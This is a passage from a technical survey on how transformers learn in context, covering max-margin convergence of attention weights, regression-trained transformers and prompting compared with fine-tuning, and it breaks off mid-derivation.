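In 2018 Daniel Soudry and colleagues proved that ordinary gradient descent drives a linear model's weights towards the same direction as the SVM solution, although the loss contains no term for the margin. *Transformers are almost optimal metalearners for linear classification* (2025) restates their result that, if a linear model can separate the data and the learning rate is small enough, the model's weights converge in direction to the maximum-margin solution.

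The reason is easiest to see with the loss $\exp(-y_i\, w \cdot x_i)$, which the more common logistic loss resembles once the groups are well apart. Once $w$ separates the data, making it longer always lowers the loss but never brings it to zero, so $w$ grows without bound. Each point's weight in the gradient is also $\exp(-y_i\, w \cdot x_i)$. If two points have values of 1 and 2 for $y_i\, w \cdot x_i$, the one nearer the boundary counts 2.7 times as much. When $w$ is ten times as long, it counts 22,000 times as much, so late in training only the nearest points still affect the direction of $w$.

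According to *Position* (2026), a paper about research practice in machine learning, Lyu and Li extended the theorem to a class of deep networks and observed growing margins in small image classifiers.

The original theorem applies unchanged to linear attention. *Transformers are almost optimal metalearners* uses a model whose prediction is linear in its trained matrix, so each whole prompt acts as one data point. The softmax removes this linearity and leads to a different kind of SVM, which separates the tokens within an input instead of separating inputs with different labels.

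### Selecting one token from each input

Tarzanagh, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers as Support Vector Machines*, analysed a single attention layer that classifies sequences. Each input has tokens $x_1, \ldots, x_T$, a query token $z$ and a label $Y$ of 1 or −1. The layer computes

$$f = \sum_{t} s_t\,(v \cdot x_t), \qquad s_t = \frac{\exp(x_t^\top W z)}{\sum_{\tau} \exp(x_\tau^\top W z)}.$$

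The matrix $W = W_K^\top W_Q$ combines the key and query matrices. The vector $v$, called the prediction head, stands in for the value matrix and everything after it. Training adjusts $W$ and leaves $v$ fixed.

The prediction head $v$ determines which token is best through the score $\gamma_t = Y\,(v \cdot x_t)$, which measures how strongly token $t$ alone would push the prediction towards the right label. Training lowers the loss by increasing $Yf$, a weighted average of these scores that cannot exceed the highest one. The lowest possible loss therefore requires all the weight to be on the highest-scoring token. No finite $W$ achieves this, because softmax weights are never exactly zero. But if $W$ ranks the best token first in every input, scaling $W$ up brings the loss arbitrarily close to the minimum.

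Many matrices rank the best tokens first. Tarzanagh and colleagues identified the limiting direction with the solution of

$$\min_{W}\; \|W\|_F \quad \text{subject to} \quad (x_{i,b_i} - x_{i,t})^\top W z_i \ge 1 \;\text{ for every } t \ne b_i \text{ and every input } i,$$

where $b_i$ is the position of the best token in input $i$ and the Frobenius norm $\|W\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. In words, this is the smallest matrix for which the best token's query-key product beats every other token's by at least one.

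Suppose a single input has the tokens (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the query is the number 1, so $W$ has only two entries, $w_1$ and $w_2$. With the prediction head $v = (1, 0)$ and the label 1, the tokens score 1 and 0, so the first is best. The only constraint is $w_1 - w_2 \ge 1$, and the solution with the smallest norm is (0.5, −0.5). This solution gives the first token an attention weight of 0.731. Multiplying the solution by 10 raises that weight to about 0.99995.

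If the label were −1, the second token would be best and the solution would be (−0.5, 0.5). If a data set contained this input with both labels, no matrix could satisfy all the constraints. The theory therefore assumes that the tokens are separable, meaning that at least one matrix satisfies all the constraints. Tarzanagh and colleagues prove that such a matrix exists for almost all data sets if the dimension of the token vectors is at least $T - 1$ and at least the number of training inputs.

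### Starting points and worse tokens

The cleanest theorem is about an idealised substitute for training, which finds the best $W$ with norm at most $R$ as $R$ grows towards infinity. If the tokens are separable and every input has a unique best token, the direction of $W$ converges to that of the SVM solution.

Gradient descent itself is harder to analyse because the loss is not convex. One theorem covers training that starts at zero and takes a very large first step. That step must rank the best tokens first, and later steps must not undo the ranking. Another theorem covers training that starts close enough to an SVM direction, with a large enough norm.

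The second theorem also applies to SVM directions that select the wrong tokens. Suppose three tokens have keys −1, 0 and 1 and scores 3, 1 and 2, and training adjusts a single number $w$ that multiplies the keys. Starting from $w = 0$, gradient descent lowers $w$ and eventually selects the best token, at −1. At $w = 2$, the best token has less than 2% of the weight, and raising $w$ improves the average score by moving weight from the worst token to the second-best. Training that starts there therefore keeps raising $w$ and selects the second-best token. *Max-Margin Token Selection in Attention Mechanism* (Tarzanagh, Li and colleagues, 2023) had introduced such locally optimal tokens for a simpler layer with one trained query vector. A locally optimal token only has to outscore the tokens that act as support vectors in its own SVM.

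### Training the query and key matrices separately

A real transformer trains $W_Q$ and $W_K$ separately rather than training their product $W$ directly, and this changes the norm that the limit minimises. The natural measure of size is half the sum of the squared entries of both matrices. Suppose $W$ stretches vectors by a factor $s$ along one direction and maps all perpendicular directions to zero. The smallest split gives each matrix a factor of $\sqrt{s}$, with size $(s + s)/2 = s$. If $W$ has several such factors, called singular values, the minimum size is their sum, which is the nuclear norm. The Frobenius norm is instead the square root of the sum of their squares.

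The two norms can rank matrices differently. A matrix with singular values 1 and 1 has a Frobenius norm of 1.41 and a nuclear norm of 2, while one with singular values 1.8 and 0 has a value of 1.8 for both norms. Separate training therefore favours matrices that act along few directions. In the two-token example, $W$ has only one column, so the two norms are equal.

Tarzanagh and colleagues proved the nuclear-norm result only for the idealised procedure with a norm limit. Julistiono, Tarzanagh and Azizan report in *Optimizing Attention with Mirror Descent* (2024) that Heejune Sheen and colleagues later proved it for gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

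### Experiments on random data

Tarzanagh and colleagues tested the theory on small random problems. In one set, they ran 500 problems for each dimension of the token vectors, each with five inputs of five tokens. As the dimension grew, the share of runs that selected the best tokens approached 100%. When the SVM for the best tokens had a small margin or no solution, gradient descent tended to settle on other tokens with a larger margin.

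They also replaced the linear prediction head with a small MLP, which is closer to a transformer layer. The best output may then be a mixture of several tokens, and a direction that selects only one cannot produce it. They conjectured that the weights instead take the form

$$W \approx W_{\mathrm{fin}} + C\, W_{\mathrm{svm}}, \qquad C \to \infty.$$

The growing part suppresses the unwanted tokens and gives the selected ones equal query-key products. The finite part sets the proportions among the selected tokens. For example, to give two selected tokens weights of 0.75 and 0.25, it must make their query-key products differ by $\log 3 \approx 1.1$.

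The test used three inputs of four tokens, with 500 runs for each of four dimensions. In the higher dimensions, the average correlation between the trained weights and the formula exceeded 0.99. The SVM that selects a single token fitted poorly. But Tarzanagh and colleagues took the selected tokens and their proportions from the trained weights before applying the formula, and they discarded runs in which any token's weight fell between $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-3}$. The experiment therefore supports the claim about direction but does not show that the formula can predict which tokens a layer will select.

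### Where ordinary training departs from the theorems

| Assumption | Ordinary training of a language model |
|---|---|
| One attention layer | Dozens of layers change one another's inputs |
| Fixed, linear prediction head | Value matrices, MLPs and output layer all train at once |
| Separable tokens | Examples far outnumber dimensions, so the proof of separability does not apply |
| Suitable starting point | Weights start at random |
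| Gradient descent on the whole data set | Optimisers such as Adam use small batches and rescale their steps |
| Training without end | Training stops, and weight decay often shrinks the weights along the way |

Some results do not assume a fixed prediction head. *Max-Margin Token Selection* gives conditions under which, for the idealised procedure with norm limits, the prediction head converges to an ordinary SVM that separates the selected tokens by label, while attention converges to its own SVM. Inputs that are not support vectors for the prediction head then impose weaker constraints on attention.

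When attention and a linear output layer are trained jointly, the output layer can also be the only part that converges to an SVM solution. *How Transformers Learn Regular Language Recognition* (2025) analyses a transformer that learns to check whether two tokens are equal. Attention first learns a pattern that makes the two classes separable. That pattern then persists while the output layer grows and converges to the maximum-margin direction.

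The optimiser also affects which SVM solution attention approaches. Julistiono and colleagues studied mirror descent, which generalises gradient descent by allowing other measures of step size. In their version, a number $p$ sets the measure, and $p = 2$ gives ordinary gradient descent. From a suitable starting point, the attention weights converge in direction to an SVM solution that minimises $\big(\sum_{ij} |W_{ij}|^p\big)^{1/p}$ instead of the Frobenius norm. A value of $p$ near 1 favours matrices with a few large entries. The limit for gradient descent may therefore not apply to a model trained with Adam.

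They then trained transformers with several layers to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The sizes in the table give both the number of layers and the number of heads per layer.

| Test accuracy | Size 3 | Size 4 | Size 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $p = 1.1$ | 83.5% | 83.4% | 83.7% |
| $p = 2$ (gradient descent) | 81.7% | 81.1% | 82.2% |
| $p = 3$ | 82.6% | 82.4% | 82.0% |

As the theory suggests, $p = 1.1$ produced fewer large weights. The key matrices had 18,206 entries with magnitude at least 0.06, compared with 27,224 under gradient descent. Sparser weights do not easily explain the accuracies, since $p = 3$ also beat gradient descent at two of the three sizes. On CIFAR-10 images, Adam and every value of $p$ reached about 82%.

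### Next-token prediction, embeddings and induction heads

A theory of two-class labels needs adapting for language models, which predict the next token. *Mechanics of Next Token Prediction with Self-Attention* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) derives a priority order among tokens from the training data. Suppose two sequences end in the same token. One contains A and B and continues with A, and the other contains B and C and continues with B. For sequences ending in that token, A has priority over B, and B over C. If a third sequence with the same ending contains A and B but continues with B, A and B are tied.

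The corresponding SVM finds the smallest matrix that separates tokens of different priority by at least one and gives tied tokens equal query-key products. Li and colleagues prove that gradient descent converges to this matrix's direction from any starting point, and that a finite part of the weights sets the proportions among tied tokens. This confirms the conjectured form of $W$ in a special case. In 100 random problems with a vocabulary of six tokens, the average correlation with the SVM solution was about 0.987 after 4,000 steps.

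The proof relies on two assumptions that make the loss convex. First, the output layer must match each token's embedding perfectly and respond to no other token. This is possible only if the vocabulary is no larger than the number of embedding dimensions, but GPT-3 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and only 12,288 dimensions. Second, the next token must already occur in the input. In experiments with a more general output layer or a squared loss, training again converged to locally optimal solutions.

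Varied text poses another difficulty because the same two words can occur together with either one as the continuation, and each such reversal creates a tie between them. If, for every final token, all the tokens that appear before it are tied, the SVM solution is zero and the theorem predicts finite weights and no hard selection. Real text may well contain enough reversals to remove much of the priority order.

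In *Attention with Trained Embeddings Provably Selects Important Tokens*, Wu, Shevchenko and colleagues (2025) also train the embeddings. After one gradient step, each token's embedding has moved along the output vector $v$ in proportion to how much more often the token occurs in positive than in negative texts. They then hold the embeddings fixed and train the query. If the query's direction converges, the limiting direction selects every informative token and is the maximum-margin direction for the tokens it selects.

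This theorem assumes that each text contains exactly one informative token and that all other tokens are equally common in both classes. It also requires an extremely high dimension, more than $10^{89}$ for ten texts of ten tokens each. This bound reflects the method of proof, and the result may still hold in smaller models. When Wu and colleagues trained all the parameters of one- and two-layer models on IMDB and Yelp reviews, the query aligned most with the words that best distinguished positive from negative reviews. This supports the account of which tokens matter, but it does not test whether the query approaches the maximum-margin direction.

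Induction heads are attention heads that copy what followed an earlier match. Gonon, Cordonnier and Boumal (2026) studied them in *Gaussian Match-and-Copy*, using a task built from random vectors in which the query is correlated with one hidden token and the answer depends on the token after it. Standard transformers solved the task by forming a head that marks each token's predecessor and, in a later layer, an induction head. Both heads appeared just as the loss dropped sharply, as earlier researchers had found in language models.

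For a minimal attention-only model of this circuit, they prove that the weights grow logarithmically and converge in direction to a maximum-margin separator. Finite weights might have been enough to minimize the squared-error loss they use, so the proof rules them out using the geometry of the data. The theorem requires several technical conditions, and it assumes that the loss approaches zero during training rather than proving that it does.

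### A limit that training does not reach

The limit may be irrelevant if training takes too long to approach it. In the two-token example, suppose the loss is $-f$, the step size is 1, and training starts from zero. The weights point in the right direction from the first step, but the gradient shrinks as the better token gains weight. The gap $w_1 - w_2$ reaches 10 after about 11,000 steps and 20 only after about 240 million.

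The direction can also converge slowly. For ordinary gradient descent, Julistiono and colleagues define the error as one minus the correlation with the SVM solution, and bound it after $k$ steps by a constant times $(\log\log k)^2/\log k$. Without the constant, this expression falls from 0.50 after a million steps to 0.40 after a trillion. It is only an upper bound, and they cite a much faster rate that Bhavya Vasudeva and colleagues proved for nearly orthogonal tokens. Still, the experiments by Li and colleagues and the tests with MLP heads both used normalised gradient descent, which keeps the step length constant so that the weights grow quickly, so their high correlations are weak evidence of how close an ordinary run would get.

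Before training converges, the query's direction depends on details that don't affect its limit, such as the loss function. *Max-Margin Token Selection* shows that with the loss $-Yf$, inputs whose best token has a high score influence the query most, whereas with the logistic loss, inputs whose best token has a low score do. If training stops early, the model keeps some of this bias.

In the theory's favour, attention becomes sparse long before the limit. A token whose query-key product is 11.5 higher than those of 1,000 other tokens receives 99% of the weight. In their earlier paper, Tarzanagh and colleagues trained a standard vision transformer on CIFAR-10 for 400 epochs (passes through the data). The attention used for classification was at first spread widely over the image, but concentrated on a few patches as the last layer's query-key weights grew.

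The theorems offer a reason for this pattern. With a linear prediction head, training favours putting all the attention on one token, which requires the weights to keep growing. But attention becomes sparser when the weights grow in almost any direction, not just that of the SVM solution. Among matrices that select the same tokens in the training data, the SVM solution differs from the others only in how it treats new inputs, and Tarzanagh and colleagues list this kind of generalisation as an open problem. They did not compare the vision transformer's weights with an SVM solution.

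Nobody seems to have made that comparison for a pretrained language model either, although other researchers have measured how selectively such a model's heads attend. In the nearest test, which is indirect, Jia and Diaz-Rodriguez (2025) used the theorem by Li and colleagues to predict when a model trained on two topics will drift from one to the other (*Dynamics of Spontaneous Topic Changes in Next Token Prediction with Self-Attention*). In their one-layer model, the topic changes only if a lower-priority token outnumbers every higher-priority token of the current topic, and longer inputs make a change less likely. They also tested current language models, in which neither longer nor more ambiguous prompts appreciably increased topic changes.

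That result is compatible with the SVM account, but a model could stay on topic for many other reasons. The prediction also depends on the norm staying finite, and Jia and Diaz-Rodriguez fix the norm of the SVM direction at 1. If a higher-priority token's query-key product is larger by 1, three copies of a lower-priority token together outweigh it. If it is larger by 10, it would take more than 22,000 copies, and in the limit of infinite norm no number would be enough.

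## Experiments on small transformers trained to do regression

The theorems about training cover one or two simplified layers. To find out what a more complete transformer learns, researchers train a small one from scratch on only regression problems. For each prompt, they draw a random function, compute its outputs at random inputs and write the input-output pairs as a sequence $x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2, \ldots$ The model learns to predict each output from its input and the earlier pairs. The researchers then give it new prompts and check which known regression method its predictions match.

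In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) trained a GPT-2-style model in this way on linear functions of 20 variables. Without noise, least squares recovers such a function exactly from 20 examples. The transformer's squared error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40, compared with about 1 for always predicting zero. Simpler baselines did far worse. The model also handled functions very unlike those in its training, so Garg and colleagues concluded that it had learned an algorithm rather than memorised answers.

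In *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) varied the depth of the model and the noise in the data. Depending on both, the model's predictions came closest to those of gradient descent, exact least squares or ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large coefficients. Wide, deep models approached the Bayesian estimator, the best possible predictor given how the problems were generated. They also found preliminary evidence that the later layers encode the fitted coefficients nonlinearly.

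Von Oswald and colleagues found the closest match between a trained network and gradient descent, using the simplest network. They trained a single layer of linear attention on prompts of ten examples with ten-dimensional inputs and compared it with one step of gradient descent. The two had the same loss and almost the same predictions. Their predictions also changed at nearly the same rate with each coordinate of the new input, so they implied nearly the same linear model. Up to rescalings that cancel out, the trained weights matched weights built by hand to implement the gradient step, and weights halfway between the two sets worked equally well. The losses still agreed on inputs of a different scale from those in training, so the layer and the gradient step also fail in the same way.

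### Why matching predictions does not identify an algorithm

Most of the other experiments compared only predictions, and Ahuja and Lopez-Paz (2023), in *A Closer Look at In-Context Learning under Distribution Shifts*, showed why that is weak evidence. Training minimises the average squared error, and the predictor with the lowest possible squared error is always the expected answer given the prompt. If the true coefficients come from a standard Gaussian distribution and the noise has variance $\sigma^2$, this expected answer is

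$$\hat{y} = x_q^\top \big(X^\top X + \sigma^2 I\big)^{-1} X^\top y,$$

where the rows of $X$ are the prompt's inputs and $y$ lists their outputs. This is ridge regression, and as the noise goes to zero it becomes least squares.

Nothing in the formula is specific to transformers. Any sufficiently flexible network with enough training will approach these predictions on prompts like those it was trained on, whatever it computes internally. A close match therefore shows that training succeeded, but not whether the network inverts a matrix, takes gradient steps or interpolates between stored patterns.

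Differences show up on prompts that were rare or absent in training, because errors there hardly affect the training loss. Ahuja and Lopez-Paz trained transformers and a network without attention on ten-dimensional inputs centred on zero, then tested them on inputs with a different centre. The network without attention processes each example separately, averages the results and passes the average through further layers. Both kinds of network learned from their prompts on familiar data, though the transformers came closer to least squares. When the mean of every coordinate moved to 2, the transformers' performance declined more gently. At a mean of 4, where a typical input is about four times as long as in training, neither kind could learn from its prompt.

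### Newton's method and the problem of precision

Looking at intermediate steps is another way to tell algorithms apart. If each layer performs one step of a method, predictions read out after successive layers should improve at that method's rate.

Plain gradient descent is too slow to explain the results of Garg and colleagues. With 40 random examples in 20 dimensions, the inputs typically vary about 30 times as much in the direction of most variation as in the direction of least variation. A 12-layer model that took one gradient step per layer, using the best fixed step size, would leave almost half of the error in the direction of least variation.

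Newton's method is much faster. Least squares needs the inverse of the matrix $S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i x_i x_i^\top$, and Newton's method repeatedly improves a guess $M$ at that inverse:

$$M_{t+1} = 2M_t - M_t S M_t, \qquad I - M_{t+1}S = (I - M_t S)^2.$$

The second equation follows from the first and shows that each update squares the remaining error. Take the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4) again, with a new input of 3 and a correct answer of 6. Here $S = 2.5$. Starting from $M = 0.2$, the two methods give these predictions:

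| Further updates | Gradient descent | Newton's method |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 5.25 | 5.625 |
| 3 | 5.625 | 5.977 |
| 6 | 5.953 | 6.000 |

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, found that deeper transformers improve from layer to layer at a rate similar to that of Newton's method, which describes them better than plain gradient descent does. They trained a separate readout for each layer to get its prediction. These readouts show how much information about the answer each layer contains, but later layers may not use that information the way the readouts do. Other fast methods also have similar rates, so the rate alone doesn't show that the transformers use Newton's method.

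A solver that faithfully ran Newton's method would soon reach machine precision, but trained transformers do not. In *Can Transformers Solve Least Squares to High Precision?*, Liu, Grogan and colleagues found that the transformers' error levelled off at about $10^{-5}$, nine orders of magnitude worse than gradient descent, even when the examples fully determined the answer. The transformers also had trouble learning to multiply two lists of numbers entry by entry, an operation that Newton's method and gradient descent both depend on. *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025) therefore treats whether a standard transformer can express a high-precision algorithm separately from whether training can find it.

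Under the right conditions, training can also find an exact formula. With one input variable and no intercept, the least-squares slope is $\sum_i x_i y_i / \sum_i x_i^2$. This requires a division, whereas linear attention only multiplies and adds. *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) constructs a transformer with masked linear attention that computes the least-squares estimate for a simple regression task. It also gives an example of a trained model that used this construction. The model was trained to output the least-squares estimate itself, with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights, which favours solutions with few nonzero entries.

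### When models memorise their training problems

In the standard design, each prompt uses a new function. If the training prompts reuse a limited set of $D$ functions, the model can predict better by memorising them. In 2023 Allan Raventós and colleagues found that models trained on few functions behave like a Bayesian predictor that considers only those functions, while models trained on many behave like ridge regression.

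The two predictors can give very different predictions. Suppose the training functions are lines through the origin with slopes 1 and 3, the noise has variance 0.25, and the prompt contains (1, 2.5) and (2, 5). The memorising predictor weights each slope $w$ by $\exp(-\sum_i (y_i - w x_i)^2 / 2\sigma^2)$. The squared errors total 11.25 for slope 1 and 1.25 for slope 3, so slope 3 gets practically all the weight. Ridge regression estimates a slope of 2.38 and would approach 2.5 with more such examples.

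*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) examines when a model behaves like each of these predictors. Transformers were trained on noisy linear regression, on classification and on guessing the mix of balls in an urn. With a moderate number of training tasks, the models first resembled the general predictor and later switched to resembling the memorising one. With more tasks, the switch came later.

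Their explanation treats the trained model as a weighted average of the two predictors. After $N$ training steps, the memorising predictor has weight $1/(1 + e^{-\eta})$, where

$$\eta = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\, \Delta L(D) - \Delta K(D)^{\beta}.$$

$\Delta L$ is how much lower the memorising predictor's loss is than the general predictor's on the training tasks. The other term is how much more complex the memorising predictor is, which Wurgaft and colleagues estimated by compressing the code and data each predictor needs. The memorising predictor has to store every training task, so its complexity rises with $D$. Early in training, the complexity term dominates and favours the general predictor. The memorising predictor's advantage in loss accumulates with $N$ and can eventually outweigh the complexity term.

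For each kind of task they fitted only three numbers, $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$, across checkpoints from 11 training runs. For linear regression the formula explained on average 97% of the variance in the transformers' predictions, including those for training conditions they had not used in the fit. It also implies that the switch happens when $\eta = 0$, at

$$N^* = \left(\frac{\Delta K(D)^\beta}{\gamma\, \Delta L(D)}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}.$$

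If $\alpha$ is 0.5, for example, doubling the complexity term quadruples the training time before the switch. The urn experiments confirmed that this time grows superlinearly with the number of tasks. In these experiments, Wurgaft and colleagues also saw a slow drift towards memorising even with many tasks, which contradicts a claim by Raventós and colleagues that further training then only brings the model closer to the general predictor.

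This is one of the few accounts in the field to make new quantitative predictions that tests then confirmed. It also complicates the earlier comparisons, because whether a transformer matches ridge regression can depend on when training stops. But the formula describes only the model's outputs, so a model that behaves like ridge regression could be using gradient steps, Newton updates or some other method. The fit also covers only prompts built from the training tasks.

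### Larger coefficients

Naim, Bolte and Asher (2025), in *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, tested prompts that least squares solves exactly but that lie outside the training range. They trained 12-layer transformers on noiseless polynomials of degree one to six, with inputs and coefficients drawn between −1 and 1. At test time they kept the inputs in that range but drew the coefficients from a wider one. The table gives the mean squared errors for straight lines.

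| Coefficient range | Transformer | Nadaraya-Watson smoother | Kernel ridge regression | Exact line with clipped coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±1 | 0.000009 | 0.023 | 0.000022 | 0 |
| ±2 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.000094 | 0.22 |
| ±3 | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.00021 | 1.2 |
| ±5 | 4.29 | 0.74 | 0.00067 | 5.7 |
| ±10 | 27.06 | 2.75 | 0.0023 | 32 |

The smoother uses a Gaussian kernel, and the ridge regression uses a polynomial one. Making the coefficients ten times as large should multiply the squared error by about 100 for a method that treats all scales alike. The two kernel methods come close to this, but the transformer's error grows by a factor of three million. At ±10, the transformer's error is about 60% of the error from always predicting zero.

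Least squares, ridge regression, Newton's method, gradient descent from zero and the kernel smoother all predict a sum $\sum_i c_i y_i$, with coefficients $c_i$ that depend only on the inputs, so doubling the outputs in the prompt must double the prediction. Naim and colleagues multiplied all the outputs by a constant and found that the transformer's predictions grew by much less, which counts against describing the transformer as any of these methods. Each attention head is still exactly a kernel smoother of its own keys and values, but the whole network does not act as a kernel smoother on the examples in the prompt.

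Part of the cause is that most transformers normalise the final vector before reading out the prediction, which limits the size of the output. In a model of width 256, a plain normalisation limits the vector's length to 16, so a readout vector of length 1 can never produce a number above 16. Naim and colleagues prove that every such model has some upper limit on its output, whereas a non-constant polynomial has none. But a model they trained without the final normalisation still had an error of 36 at ±10, so the limit cannot be the only cause.

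The other suspected cause is attention. When the new input moved outside the training range, the first layer's attention narrowed until it was effectively averaging over about 1.8 tokens, as a smoother would with too narrow a bandwidth. However, flattening the attention weights did not fix the failure, whether it was done in a trained model or throughout training, and models with linear attention failed too. Narrow attention may therefore accompany the failure without causing most of it.

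A Bayesian reading fits part of the pattern, since a predictor trained only on coefficients between −1 and 1 has no basis for predicting a slope of 5. The last column of the table gives the calculated error of a rule that finds the exact line and then clips its slope and intercept to the training range. The transformer's error is similar to this rule's from ±5 upwards but much smaller at ±2, so the transformer does extrapolate a little. This reading is also incomplete, because the failure persisted in some form when Naim and colleagues rescaled the outputs in each prompt to a standard size and reversed the scaling afterwards.

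### Unfamiliar directions

Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025), in *Transformers Don’t In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*, changed the direction of the inputs instead of the scale of the coefficients. They trained GPT-2-style models on 20-dimensional problems in which all the inputs lay in a random 10-dimensional subspace. The models did well on new prompts from that subspace but badly on prompts from the 10 perpendicular dimensions, although both sets are equally hard for least squares. The error rose gradually as the researchers mixed unfamiliar directions into the inputs.

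Even on familiar prompts, the transformer's error was several orders of magnitude higher than that of least squares once there were more examples than dimensions. Based on this gap alone, the transformer could be performing ridge regression, since ridge regression's error was also far higher than that of least squares.

The failure in new directions rules out least squares on the raw inputs, but it is weaker evidence against other regression algorithms. A transformer begins by multiplying each input by an embedding matrix, and if no training input has a component in some direction, the gradient never adjusts how the matrix maps that direction. A network that ran a perfect regression algorithm on its embedded inputs could therefore still fail on the new prompts. Hill and colleagues checked whether the model was doing least squares on only the part of each input that lay in the training directions,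 and found that it was not. But components in the new directions, after passing through an untrained part of the embedding, could have disturbed that calculation as well.

In a variant of the experiment, the inputs covered all 20 dimensions but the true coefficients lay in a 10-dimensional subspace. The results were very similar. Here the Bayesian account predicts the failure, because if a coefficient was zero in every training problem, the best predictor for those problems assumes it is always zero, however strong the evidence in the prompt that it isn't.

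Hill and colleagues also used the network's internal vectors to detect unfamiliar prompts. For each prompt, they computed the two directions in which the final-layer vectors varied most. These directions were nearly always the same for familiar prompts. A test based on them accepted as familiar 94% of prompts from the training subspace and 19% of those from the perpendicular subspace. For a model trained on all 20 dimensions, it accepted more than 90% of both. Prompts that fitted the pattern tended to have lower errors (correlation −0.56).

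More varied training can remove some of these failures. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning* (2025) trained GPT-2 models on multiples of cosine functions. A model trained on multiples of a single cosine did worse the further the test functions were from that cosine. When each training prompt used a multiple of one of three cosines, the error was negligible throughout the tested range, including on functions that had zero probability in training. Transformers seem to generalize to combinations of directions that appeared separately in training, but not to new directions. *Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers* (2025) treats a pretrained transformer as giving the Bayesian answer under its training tasks, and proves related guarantees for some distribution shifts, but not all.

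### Correlated examples

Nearly all of this work draws the examples in a prompt independently, but neighbouring words in a text are related. Letey, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Correlations Change In-Context Learning*, analysed linear attention on prompts whose inputs resemble their neighbours. If $K$ is the matrix of correlations between positions and $\rho$ the variance of the noise, a prompt of $\ell$ correlated examples is worth only

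$$\ell_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{1 + \rho}{k_2 + \rho}\,\ell, \qquad k_2 = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(K^2)}{\ell},$$

independent ones. For independent examples $k_2 = 1$ and nothing is lost. Suppose the correlation between two inputs is $e^{-u/2}$ when they are $u$ positions apart, so that neighbours have a correlation of 0.61. Then $k_2$ is about 2.15, and with noise of 0.01 a prompt of 128 examples is worth about 60.

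The formula assumes that correlations are short compared with the prompt and that the new input is independent of the examples. In experiments with 32-dimensional inputs and 128 examples, it also described trained softmax models well.

In text, however, the token to be predicted also depends on the tokens just before it. When Letey and colleagues correlated the new input with the preceding examples, every model improved, but softmax attention improved much more than linear attention. This makes sense, because a softmax head can put most of its weight on a recent example with nearly the same input and copy its answer, which linear attention cannot do. The theorems about gradient descent mostly assume linear attention and independent examples, so they leave out a method that may matter more in real sequences.

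### Attention compared with state-space models

State-space models such as Mamba-2 compress the past into a fixed-size state, much as a fast-weight memory does. In *A Comparative Analysis of Attention Versus State-Space Models for In-Context Learning*, Arda, Cayci and Eryilmaz (2026) compared these models with transformers by estimating how much weight a trained model gives to observations of each age. They call the resulting curve an aggregation kernel, although it depends on age, not similarity.

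Linear attention does not discount old key-value pairs, whereas a memory that fades by a factor $\gamma$ at each step gives a pair of age $u$ the weight $\gamma^u$. Arda and colleagues prove that the best achievable weights for one layer of each kind on linear regression follow the same pattern, flat within a window for attention and exponentially decaying for the state-space model. They measure performance by regret, the total excess error over the best possible predictor as the sequence unfolds. On long sequences, attention's minimum regret is at least 15% higher than the state-space model's, because attention uses the same fixed weights at the start of a sequence, when there is little evidence, as at the end.

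They then trained one-layer versions of two practical models, Mamba-2 and a transformer with softmax attention, on two tasks of estimating a number from noisy observations. The ideal weights on the observations are flat in one task and decay exponentially in the other. On both tasks, the transformers learned flatter weights and Mamba-2 learned decaying ones. Mamba-2's regret was 1.9 times the transformer's on the flat task, and the transformer's was 4.3 times Mamba-2's on the decaying task.

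When Arda and colleagues started each model from weights biased towards the other pattern, both gaps largely closed. Each architecture can therefore represent either pattern closely, but training from an ordinary random start tends to produce the one that the architecture's simplest version computes. This is unusually direct evidence that the algebra of a simplified layer can help predict what a fuller model learns. However, the models had only one layer, and deeper models have other ways to weight earlier inputs.

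Linear attention does poorly on a harder task, in which the model had to find the one past input with the same key as the current one and then apply what it had learned to that input. Arda and colleagues prove that linear attention of any fixed depth keeps making errors at a constant rate on this task, no matter how wide it is. In experiments with 32 keys, a transformer without the softmax performed far worse than the ideal predictor, even with its MLPs. As the number of keys rose from 8 to 128, the width a softmax transformer needed to do well stayed between 10 and 24, while the width Mamba-2 needed grew rapidly.

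### From regression prompts to text

Unlike a hand-built construction, training on regression prompts shows that ordinary optimisers can find weights that let a transformer learn a new linear function from its prompt. In the simplest case, it also shows that these weights carry out a step of gradient descent. But these networks are trained directly to solve regression, and a model trained on ordinary text may use the examples in its prompt in other ways.

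Some of the failures may not carry over to language models either. Final normalisation limits the size of the answer when a model outputs a number directly, but a language model outputs probabilities for tokens and can write a large number digit by digit.

Even a small model may run more than one algorithm. In *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall*, Daniels, Davis and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 2.4 million parameters on interleaved sequences, each with its own hidden linear rule. A label marked every point where a sequence resumed. To predict the first value after a label, the model used the label to recall the right sequence. For later values, it largely ignored the label and inferred the rule from the values themselves. The second ability appeared much earlier in training, and the researchers found by removing connections that the two abilities depended on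 separate circuits. They saw a similar gap between predicting the first and second tokens of a translation task in training checkpoints of OLMo, a language model.

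## Comparisons of prompting and fine-tuning in language models

In 2022 Dai and colleagues argued that a language model implicitly fine-tunes itself on the solved examples in its prompt. Their claim concerned models pretrained on ordinary text, so researchers can test it by giving the same model the same examples, once in the prompt and once as fine-tuning data, and comparing the effects.

### The case for implicit fine-tuning

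Dai and colleagues begin by removing the softmax and the scaling factor from attention. If the columns of $X'$ are the token vectors of the solved examples, and the columns of $X$ are those of the question, a head's output for a query $q$ is then

$$W_V X (W_K X)^\top q + W_V X' (W_K X')^\top q = (W_0 + \Delta W)\, q.$$

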